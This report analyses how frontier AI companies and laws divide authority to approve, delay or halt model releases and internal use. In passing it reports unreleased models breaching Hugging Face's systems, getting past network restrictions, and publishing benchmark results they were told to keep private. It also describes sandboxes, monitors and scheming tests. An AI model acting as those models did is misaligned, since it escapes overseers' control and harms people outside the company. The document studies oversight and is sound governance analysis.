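# Dividing release authority over frontier AI within the companies that build it

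## What a release decision is and who takes part in it

Release authority over an AI model is the recognised right to approve, delay or refuse its release. It matters most at the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model is software that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can use them for many kinds of task, such as writing programs, answering chemistry questions or operating a computer for its user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, states that developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use such models in their operations. A company therefore stands to earn a great deal by releasing a new model, while much of any resulting harm would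 fall on people who had no part in the decision.

### From training to release

A developer first pre-trains a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In post-training, the developer refines the model for its intended use with further examples and rewards for good answers, typically alternating this training with tests until satisfied with the results. Engineers also add parts around the model, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests.

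Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model for real work, before or without release. It can matter as much as release does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of this practice, starts from the expectation that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a safety statement of November 2026, separates internal deployment from an earlier research stage, in which the company keeps models in sandboxes, computing environments closed off from the rest of the network. After that stage, employees can give a model access to more of the internet and to the company's chat system, code and internal infrastructure, which raises the risk, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese press summary of the statement. Outsiders see little of internal deployment and may never learn that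 a company has decided on it, even though this can be one of the company's riskier decisions about a model. When a released product misbehaves in public, the company often responds with improvements, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use generates no such public signal of a problem.

Release means making a model available to people outside the company. In June 2026, OpenAI planned to give GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before the public, at the Trump administration's request (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Giving it to the partners and opening it to the public would each count as a release. Companies also choose how much access to give. They can let people use the model only through an application, let other firms' software send it requests, let customers train it further on the company's own machines, or publish the weights for anyone to download.

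Those choices differ in how far the company can reverse them. If the model runs on the developer's machines, the developer can switch it off, but this harms everyone who has come to depend on it. Quartz (2026) reported that in the same summer, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, with roughly 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. A firm that had built a product on either model would have lost access to that model that day.

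A developer cannot shut off a model once its weights are published. Hosting sites can take down their copies, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the files can keep them, share them and remove the safeguards by further training. The developer also cannot make people install a corrected version. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore emphasizes testing before release, including tests in which the testers deliberately retrain the model to do harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) places the critical moment even earlier, when the developer chooses the training data, the model's size and how much effort to spend on safety training, because the developer cannot revise these choices once the weights are public.

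The point also applies to releases other than open weights. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. Someone whose authority begins on launch day may find that other people have already settled most of the matter.

### The four steps of a decision

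The launch decision itself has parts that different people can hold. The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divided any organisational decision into four steps, which in plain words are proposing, approving, carrying out and monitoring. For example, a product team proposes to offer a model to paying customers in March. Someone approves the proposal, perhaps with conditions, and engineers carry it out by opening access. Someone then monitors the result, which for Fama and Jensen means measuring the performance of the people involved and rewarding them accordingly. For a release, that would include checking whether the launch team kept to the conditions.

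The same people usually propose a decision and carry it out, because they know the work. Fama and Jensen call these two steps decision management, and they call approving and monitoring decision control. They argue that where the managers who take decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences, the organisations that survive give management and control of the same decision to different people. In their example from auditing, an employee who sends out bills should not also receive or record the payments, because she could pocket one and adjust the books to match. Much the same problem can arise in a release without any dishonesty. If one manager proposes a launch, approves it, runs it and then reports on how it went, an honest misjudgement can pass through all four steps with nobody placed to notice it.

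The rule applies to each decision separately. A research director can propose a training run and judge whether someone else's launch should go ahead, as long as she does not have sole charge of both the management and the control of either decision.

Fama and Jensen compared large corporations, professional partnerships, mutual funds and insurers, and nonprofits, and saw much the same boards and hierarchies in all of them. This is evidence about which arrangements last, but it does not show that separating the steps of a decision leads to better results, and the losses they considered were those of the owners. They allow an exception for small firms where one or two people own the business and have all the relevant knowledge. Combining the steps is efficient there because the people deciding bear the losses from their own mistakes. A founder with a large stake in an AI developer might claim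 this exception, but it fits her case badly because she would bear the company's losses from a bad release and few of the losses of people outside it. For the same reason, approval by the shareholders' representatives protects the shareholders better than it protects the public.

### Advising, deciding, vetoing, overruling

People who take part in the approving step can have different powers over it. An adviser supplies facts or an opinion that the decider may ignore. For example, a biologist may tell the chief executive that the model's answers about pathogens worry her, and the launch may still go ahead. The decider makes the decision, as the chief executive does by signing the launch order. A veto is the right to stop a decision without persuading those who favour it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch countdown, in which each station answers in turn and a single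 "no-go" holds the rocket, however good the arguments for flying. Overruling means replacing a decision that someone else has already made, as when a product head offers early access to fifty customers and the chief executive then cancels the offer.

Job titles and policies often blur these powers. If the chief executive can overrule a security chief's "veto" the same afternoon, the veto amounts to advice and a short delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that warning, auditing, publishing a report and recommending a halt do not amount to control. They want anyone who overrides a serious warning to be named in a permanent record.

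A written condition for halting a model's development or deployment has no effect until someone with the authority to do so declares that the model has met it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, covers twelve developers with a safety framework, meaning published rules that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and decisions. As of December 2025, nine of the frameworks included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. OpenAI has also built a technical control that, according to IT之家, stops a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction, but the control does not settle who may give that instruction or who would dare to.

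The right to decide on a release and the power to decide it can belong to different people. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, gave these their standard names, formal authority for the right to decide and real authority for effective control over decisions. If a board must approve every major release but approves whatever the chief executive brings to it, the board has formal authority and the chief executive has real authority. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar pattern in ordinary companies, where shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

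They attribute this to information, and a simplified version of their model shows how it works. A superior has the right to choose among projects. She learns enough to judge for herself with probability *E*, and her subordinate does so with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If only he is informed, he recommends the one he prefers, and she accepts it because she might choose something worse on her own. He therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. As an invented example, suppose a busy chief executive has a one-in-five chance of understanding a proposed release well enough to judge it, and the team behind it has a nine-in-ten chance. The team then in effect makes the choice 72 per cent of the time, though the chief executive signs every decision. In a further 8 per cent of cases, neither knows enough and nothing goes ahead.

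Lack of time lowers *E*. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors who take no interest until the annual report arrives usually have to accept it as it is. A board that first sees the safety tests just before a launch is in the same position.

The model assumes that the subordinate's favourite project is, on average, good for the superior too. An uninformed superior does well to accept the recommendation only because of this assumption, which may be false when the project is the release of an AI system that might do serious harm. If it is false, a decision-maker who cannot judge the evidence would do better to refuse the release than to approve it.

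### The participants

The research team that trained a model is low in the company's hierarchy but holds most of the knowledge about the model. Its members know which data went in, where the model behaves oddly and which problems they patched in a hurry. Much of this is what Fama and Jensen call specific information, detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on. Researchers generally want their work used. They also have career interests, which in Aghion and Tirole's model are enough to bias a recommendation, because the subordinate favours the project that brings him more skill, standing or comfort.

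Evaluation and safety staff test the model for dangerous capabilities and try to break its safeguards. They know what the tests found and what the tests left out. The second is often more useful because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses, performance in tests before release does not reliably predict real-world risk. These staff tend to want more time and stronger safeguards. They have reason to be cautious, since people are more likely to blame them for a disaster than for a delay, but they also work for the company that wants to launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that the person who challenges a decision be someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on it going through, which at many companies would rule out a safety team that reports to the head of product.

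Product heads know the customers, the contracts and when a rival is likely to launch. They answer for sales and want a release they can plan around. They can be a source of pressure, but they also often know best how people will use the model, and a misuse that no tester imagined may be obvious to someone who reads customer complaints.

The chief executive hears from every department and from investors, governments and competitors. She has the broadest view of anyone involved in the decision, but the least time to consider each issue. She wants the company to survive and to stay at the frontier, and competition makes those two aims hard to tell apart. The pace of development can also push a company to put speed ahead of risk management.

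The board of directors stands above her. It can hire, dismiss and set the pay of the top managers, and can approve or refuse their major proposals. It may delegate detailed work to committees, such as one for audit and one for safety. Directors rely largely on managers for what they know. Fama and Jensen therefore expect a working board to include several senior managers, so that each can inform the board about the others, and to seek information from lower in the company. They see outside directors as arbiters when managers disagree, kept honest by the wish to protect their reputations. It is doubtful that a reputation for sound business judgement also makes a director alert to harm outside the company.

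A few developers also have a controlling trust or foundation, which has a stated public purpose and can usually choose some or all of the directors. Its members have the least reason to care about next quarter's revenue. They also work least closely with the model, and they may learn of a release after the board has approved it.

The people with the strongest formal claim to decide are mostly those who know the model least. Those who know it best also have the most personal reasons to want it launched or, in the case of safety staff, held back. To divide release authority sensibly, a company has to work out at which level to make each decision, whose knowledge must reach the decider beforehand, and how to choose the people who decide.

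## How developers divide release authority today, and what the law asks of them

Most of the large Western developers have published some information about who holds formal authority over their releases, but it is scattered across safety frameworks, company filings and agreements with regulators. Developers can be compared by who advises on a release, who decides, who can overrule that decision and who appoints the people who can overrule it. Appointments matter because a director who owes her seat to the chief executive is badly placed to overrule him.

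The documents differ in age and detail. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) describes the company's decision-making in an appendix. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering, describes who elects its directors. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers, and the last five rows of the table rely mainly on their reading of those frameworks.

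| Developer | Who advises | Who decides a release | Who can overrule | Who appoints the overruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, which the chief executive or his delegate appoints | Chief executive or his delegate | The board, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release | The foundation, which appoints the company's directors and whose own board supplies the committee |
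| Anthropic | Staff and outside experts, largely at the company's discretion (2025 policy) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy); unclear in the 2026 prospectus | The board, through its general powers | A trust for four of seven directors; the founders' votes for the other three |
| Google DeepMind | Unnamed governance bodies, with an unclear role | Not clearly assigned | Little or no board role described | Shareholders of the parent company |
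| Microsoft | A Chief Responsible AI Officer, with unclear duties | Senior executives with delegated authority over risk | Little or no board role described | Shareholders |
| Meta | Leaders from several disciplines, and outside experts "where relevant" | A leadership team | Little or no board role described | Shareholders |
| xAI | No regular reporting described | Not clearly assigned | Little or no board role described | Shareholders of the parent company |
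| Amazon | The team that tests the model | Senior leadership | Little or no board role described | Shareholders |

### OpenAI

When OpenAI plans a launch that falls under its framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads the test reports. The group judges how dangerous the model's capabilities are and how much risk would remain with the safeguards in place. It then sends a recommendation, with reasons, to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a person he designates. The leadership makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk on the company's behalf. It can also decide without hearing from the group, since OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster", or delay the decision.

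The chief executive or his delegate also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, and the chair, a rotating post, makes the final decision within the group. OpenAI uses short terms to keep perspectives fresh and allows reappointment to retain experience. But a leader who had tired of a cautious member could wait for her term to end instead of dismissing her.

The group does have some influence. It can ask for deeper testing of a model that seems close to the most dangerous capability level, and it can consult outside experts, for instance on biological risk. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Staff who knew to ask could therefore find out if the chief executive had launched a model against the group's advice,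 which might make him hesitate to do so.

Control of a single launch also matters less if the same person can change the standard for every launch. As with launches, the group makes a recommendation on proposed amendments to the framework, and the chief executive decides. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must then publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions constrain OpenAI, but the framework assigns the judgements to an unspecified "we", and the chief executive makes all final decisions.

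OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced this on 18 August 2026. The announcement came after an upcoming model, Astra, had possibly reached Critical, the framework's highest threshold for cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In April 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. But in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model and linked to the April 2025 update as the framework it had applied.

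The old division of roles seems to have stayed in place after the announcement. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the company's rules for documenting the safety of training runs as still in development. OpenAI's safety statement of November 2026 adds safety reviews between the stages of a model's development, but it still refers to the advisory group and the foundation's committee. That same month, *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) still described the release decision as belonging to the chief executive or his delegate. A new framework could change this quickly, and under the April 2025 rules the chief executive would be the one to approve it.

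The board can overrule him. In September 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, as it announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the committee can look into the company's processes, review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. In October 2025 OpenAI converted its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls that corporation, and the committee is now a committee of the foundation's board.

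The restructuring also brought a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general. Stokel-Walker reports that the memorandum gives the committee explicit authority to require changes to safety procedures and to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

To see why that last condition matters, suppose that a new model tests below every threshold, the advisory group recommends a launch and the chief executive agrees. Some committee members doubt that the tests captured how the model behaves when it has hours to work and access to the internet. If the committee could only enforce the framework, it would have no grounds to act, because nobody has broken it. The memorandum lets the committee veto the release without proving a violation, before customers have come to depend on the model.

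The chief executive does not appoint the people who hold this veto. The foundation owns 26 per cent of the commercial company and, under the same memorandum, can appoint and remove all of its directors. But the separation is far from complete, because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Bret Taylor chairs both. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with this overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

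OpenAI has taken some account of the problem. Kolter sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board and the committee in September 2026, attends the company's board as an observer without a vote. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the US government, so at least one person near the top should be able to read a test report critically. Most of what he reads will still come from the company, however. The committee can demand information, which helps if its members know what to ask for, but the chief executive appoints the group that prepares the central assessment.

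### Anthropic

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gave a named officer part of the release decision. Stelling and colleagues describe the roles in version 2.2, of May 2025. Staff sent one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer's duties included approving training and deployment decisions and overseeing the policy, including whether it had enough resources. Before releasing a model, the company shared the decision and its reasoning with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body.

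Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer counted as a decision-maker or as a check on the decision-makers. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the officer can be both without contradiction, since approving and monitoring are both part of decision control. It is less clear whether the officer could have resisted a chief executive who wanted to launch. The board and the trust learned of the decision in time to object, but receiving a report does not give them the power to veto it.

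Staff could also report suspected breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and Anthropic promised to create a way to bring complaints about the officer's conduct to the board. Anthropic replaced this policy with a third version in February 2026, so the 2025 roles described here may have changed.

The October 2026 prospectus covers a different layer of authority, the choice of directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to be an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. Through a special class of shares, it can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, which Stokel-Walker puts at four of the seven directors. A company set up by the co-founders holds another special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to the stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. The other voters therefore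 cannot elect any of those three directors against the founders' wishes.

The trust thus has power over directors, but not directly over releases. If the trustees thought a model too dangerous to launch, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected, and those directors would then have to overrule the chief executive. This could easily take longer than the time left before the launch. The trust's majority on the board is also thin, so if the board decides by simple majority, one trust-elected director siding with the other three would be enough to let a launch go ahead. Dismissing the chief executive would be more drastic still, and might not last. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in 2023, and he returned within days.

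The directors would also be overruling colleagues. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is a director, and Daniela Amodei, the president, chairs the board. Both are co-founders and members of the company that holds the 50.1 per cent.

Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told him he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. In most companies, management makes any decision that is not reserved for the board. Frazier also described the choice of five trustees as "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The founders helped choose the first trustees, which he thought could either preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

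The trust's hold over the board may have limits. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's reading of the prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the co-founders are to receive a class of shares that votes only on certain limited matters, and his conclusion presumably depends on those votes. He expects the founders largely to run the company until enough of them have left, and he considers the trust better suited to good governance in general than to AI safety. The prospectus does list AI safety among the trustees' fields of expertise. If Mowshowitz is right about the votes, the trust appoints the people who can overrule decisions at Anthropic only as long as the founders and staff do not combine against it.

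The arrangement still has some merit. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. A director could cite that duty when voting against a profitable release, but it would be of little use to her if the decision never came before the board.

### The other developers

At Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, release decisions seem to go through the ordinary management hierarchy. Microsoft delegates authority over risk to designated senior executives, which Stelling and colleagues regard as the clearest assignment of ownership in the twelve frameworks. It also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but the framework does not clearly define the job. Independent internal auditors review Microsoft's framework, but they might check only whether staff followed the procedure, not whether the procedure controls the risk. Meta refers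 to a leadership team and to advice from leaders in several disciplines, but does not give anyone the job of challenging them.

Amazon is more specific about who must be told of a worrying test result. If a test shows that a model has crossed one of the company's critical thresholds, the testing team reports it to the senior vice president in charge of the model's development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The vice president has an obvious interest in the model going ahead, but would find it harder to set a warning aside quietly when the other two have also received it. The reporting rule does not settle whose view prevails if the three disagree.

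Google DeepMind and xAI are less specific. Google DeepMind mentions "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review updates to its framework, but Stelling and colleagues could not establish whether these bodies advise or oversee. xAI is weak on its decision procedure and its reporting to senior management, for which it received a score of zero. If it judges a risk "material and unjustifiable", xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", so whoever is in charge at the time decides whether to do so.

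xAI's framework also shows why it matters who can amend such a document. A draft contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber capability. Whatever the reason for the change, removing a threshold also removes any veto that depends on it.

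Some smaller developers divide release authority differently. At Naver, a South Korean company, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, has a governance board made up of its Chief Responsible AI Officer, its head of responsible AI, its head of technology risk and its general counsel, none of them a product head. Cohere's chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist, who presumably understands the models but may also have built them. The chief executive therefore need not make the final decision. However, these companies do not release the most capable models, and it is easier to adopt a strict rule before following it becomes expensive.

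The leading Chinese developers publish very little that answers the four questions. Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI committed at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so by the time of the study. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither made the commitment nor published a framework. Three non-Chinese developers, Mistral AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, had made the same commitment and also failed to keep it. Some of these companies may decide on releases carefully, but outsiders cannot check rules they have not seen, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model from one of them cannot tell who approved it.

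### How the frameworks score

The study behind these comparisons comes from SaferAI, a research organisation, and first appeared in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues drew up 65 weighted criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria under four equally weighted headings, including risk governance, and scored each of the twelve frameworks on every criterion. A framework scores 0 if it does not mention the matter, 50 if it covers it moderately well but with important gaps, and 100 if it meets the highest standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring of the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

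Overall scores are low, with a median of 18 per cent. Anthropic's 2025 policy scores highest at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33. On governance alone the median is 20 per cent, with Anthropic at 49, OpenAI at 35, Microsoft at 25, Amazon at 21, xAI at 16, Meta at 15 and Google DeepMind at 12. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 75 per cent on governance, its highest score under any of the four headings.

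Within governance, the scores for decision-making are uneven. Ten of the twelve frameworks score at least 50 per cent for having a defined procedure to decide whether a model goes ahead, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 each score 75. But nine score 25 or less for naming who owns the risks. The median score for having a management risk committee is zero, and only G42's framework describes one in any detail. On escalation, which the study measures largely by incident response plans, NVIDIA scores 75 per cent and Anthropic, xAI and G42 score 50, while Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft score 10 or less.

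Companies have found it easier to write down the steps of a decision than to say whose decision it is. This may explain why the study gives most developers good marks for their decision procedures, yet concludes that it is not clear who has the final decision or veto rights over actions such as pausing development. A framework can specify the tests, the reports and the order in which people read them, and still be vague about who may stop the process, which is the point that matters most in a dispute.

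High scores also need careful reading, because the study measures whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. A company that let its head of sales alone decide every launch could score respectably if it described his criteria in enough detail. OpenAI receives 90 per cent for having an advisory committee but only 50 per cent for whether anyone can challenge management, partly because its leadership can decide without that committee. The second score is a better guide to who would prevail in a disagreement.

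Stelling and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Companies may do more than they publish or less than they promise. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a report on them. Choosing between a score of 25 and a score of 50 also involves judgement. Finally, SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which ranks third overall and scores particularly well on governance.

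A more important limit for release authority is that the study considers only the safety frameworks. OpenAI's score of 90 per cent for board oversight rests on the passage that lets the board reverse a decision. The score does not take into account the memorandum with California, which contains the committee's power to halt a release outright. The study also leaves out the terms on which Anthropic's trust elects directors, except where the framework repeats them. The scores are good evidence of what developers commit to in their frameworks, but weaker evidence of who could lawfully stop a release, because that depends just as much on charters, share classes and agreements with the state.

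### Duties to describe an arrangement and duties to have one

Legislators can require a developer to describe how it divides release authority, which helps outsiders see what the company has chosen but doesn't limit the choice. They can also limit the choice by requiring a certain kind of division.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, is mostly of the first sort. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from internal use of its models. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and the internal governance practices it uses to implement the framework. In effect, this requires the company to have such practices. But the Act does not specify who must make the deployment decision or require that anyone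 be able to veto it.

According to Stelling and colleagues, the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to word their frameworks cautiously. If one developer writes that its head of safety can stop any release, another writes that its leadership considers safety advice as appropriate, and both launch a model over the objections of their safety staff, only the first has broken its framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments can create legal exposure, but reply that this exposure is part of the accountability frameworks are supposed to provide. That is a fair answer, but companies still have an incentive to avoid specific commitments.

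OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, is an example of what a company may produce when the law requires it to describe its practices. It is both OpenAI's framework under the Californian Act and the public summary of its framework under European rules. A model whose remaining risk is within acceptable levels "may be approved" for further development, for internal use where applicable and for deployment, but the passage does not name the approver. A short chapter on responsibility lists the legal entities accountable for compliance, OpenAI OpCo LLC for California and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the European Union. It refers readers to the appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for how the company decides on deployment, and that appendix does mention the chief executive.

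Oddly, the document gives more detail about how it can be amended than about who may release a model. It lists the officers who may propose changes and puts the legal department in charge of the process. Material updates go to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee and the Irish company's board for oversight, and OpenAI commits to publishing its reasons within 30 days. These are useful safeguards against quietly weakening the framework.

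The European Union comes closer to requiring an arrangement. Its AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, whose signatories must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. A separate commitment in the Code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, requires signatories to define who oversees the management of systemic risk, who owns the risks, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. They must divide these tasks among the board, executives, operational teams, and internal or external assurance providers.

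The Code also describes an arrangement that will normally satisfy the commitment, in which a board committee oversees the risks and the executive who monitors them does not also run research or product development. This is close to Fama and Jensen's separation of management from control, but companies may adapt the roles to their own structure. The Code requires them to assign responsibility for overseeing risk but does not require them to give anyone a veto over a release, so a board committee that receives quarterly reports and never stops anything could meet the description.

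At OpenAI, the board of the Irish subsidiary exercises this oversight "for EU purposes". The foundation's committee in the United States can halt releases, while the Irish board has a general duty to oversee. OpenAI's published framework does not specify what happens if the Irish directors consider a model too risky for Europe after the chief executive has approved it for everyone. The framework also applies to models used inside the company only in some cases, and then only to the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

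New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach to California's. It relies on large developers to publish safety protocols they design themselves and to report serious incidents to the state. Whether the Act guarantees an independent veto therefore depends on what each developer has written in its protocol.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is voluntary, though its terms look more like a required arrangement. Signatories face no legal penalty if they let the commitments lapse. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but Amazon and Microsoft did not. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The board committee could be a real addition for Anthropic, whose 2025 policy did not designate a risk committee of the board.

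The accord has already had some effect on outside access to developers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that OpenAI has given four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems, and that the company links this to its commitments under the accord. METR will carry out two assessments centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will study models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. The assessors can see unreleased versions of models, source code and training data, and can talk to the engineers. This is far more access than outside testers usually get,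 and it could give the foundation's committee evidence that has not passed through the chief executive's appointees. The terms OpenAI has announced let the assessors monitor and report, but not stop anything.

Of all these instruments, the memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general most plainly gives a power to halt releases to a body the chief executive does not appoint. It binds only OpenAI, and it came about because the company wanted to restructure and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing its plans.

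The power to halt releases has limits even at OpenAI. In November 2026 California sued the company, and the attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control and a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The courts have yet to test these claims. But OpenAI had not released the model that broke into Hugging Face, so a power to halt releases would not have prevented the breach. The committee's authority to require changes to safety procedures might have prevented it, if its members had known in time how the company was running its tests.

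## Listing the decisions and grading them

To prevent a breach like the one at Hugging Face, a company needs more than control over releases. It can start with a decision register, which lists each decision the company must make about a model, along with its grade, decider, advisers and veto holders. The list has to come first because a company cannot assign a decision it has not identified.

### Decisions before release

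OpenAI now places safety reviews between research, internal deployment and external deployment. The reviews consider whether the protections together are enough for what the model can do and what it can access. During training, OpenAI cannot yet rely on the model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend), so it depends on sandboxes and monitoring and gives the model no live internet access. Once employees use the model for real work, alignment and controls in the surrounding system matter more. A good result in research is weak evidence for the next stage because a model without access to company files, for example, has had no chance to leak them.

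A company may have to decide about safeguards even for a model it does not plan to release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to deploy it.

A company also has to make decisions while a training run is under way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks that summer. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller runs produced evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. After another model got past the network restrictions in September, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

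Later that month OpenAI published guidelines under which a team would need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case can include a test score, but it must also explain why the score supports the conclusion, and critics can challenge that explanation.

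*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news account of the guidelines by 卜, describes the procedure. The training team explains how its training discourages bad behaviour, how the sandbox contains the model and how monitors would catch misbehaviour. Another team member looks for flaws in this case and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior reviewers, each of whom can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must activate a plan to pause every affected run.

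OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj 2026) reports that by November the company nevertheless required every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case. This rule makes it harder to run such a job without arguing that it is safe, but a weak case would satisfy it if someone approved it.

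The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, not internal or external deployment. For internal deployment, *AI Behind Closed Doors* had proposed two new bodies in 2025, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, to supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's policies through technical monitoring and human review. Before staff used a model, the company would test it for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Employees' level of access would depend on their needs and perhaps their security clearance.

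This splits one decision about a model into several about who may use it and for what. The proposal draws on how other industries control biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides before anyone sells them. It is a first prototype by its own description. The comparison also has limits, because a pesticide in a laboratory can't help design the next one, as an AI model can.

The case for some control of this kind grew stronger in July 2026. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was told to keep its benchmark results private but got onto the internet and posted them publicly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the Hugging Face breach to a new aircraft that crashed on a test flight and "fell on people who weren't even passengers".

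### Decisions after release

A model can also become more capable after its developer finishes training it. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several ways this happens. Users can let the model do more computation before it answers. Engineers can build tools and other software around it. Someone with restricted assets, such as classified data on software flaws, can combine them with the model and get results that its developer could not have tested for.

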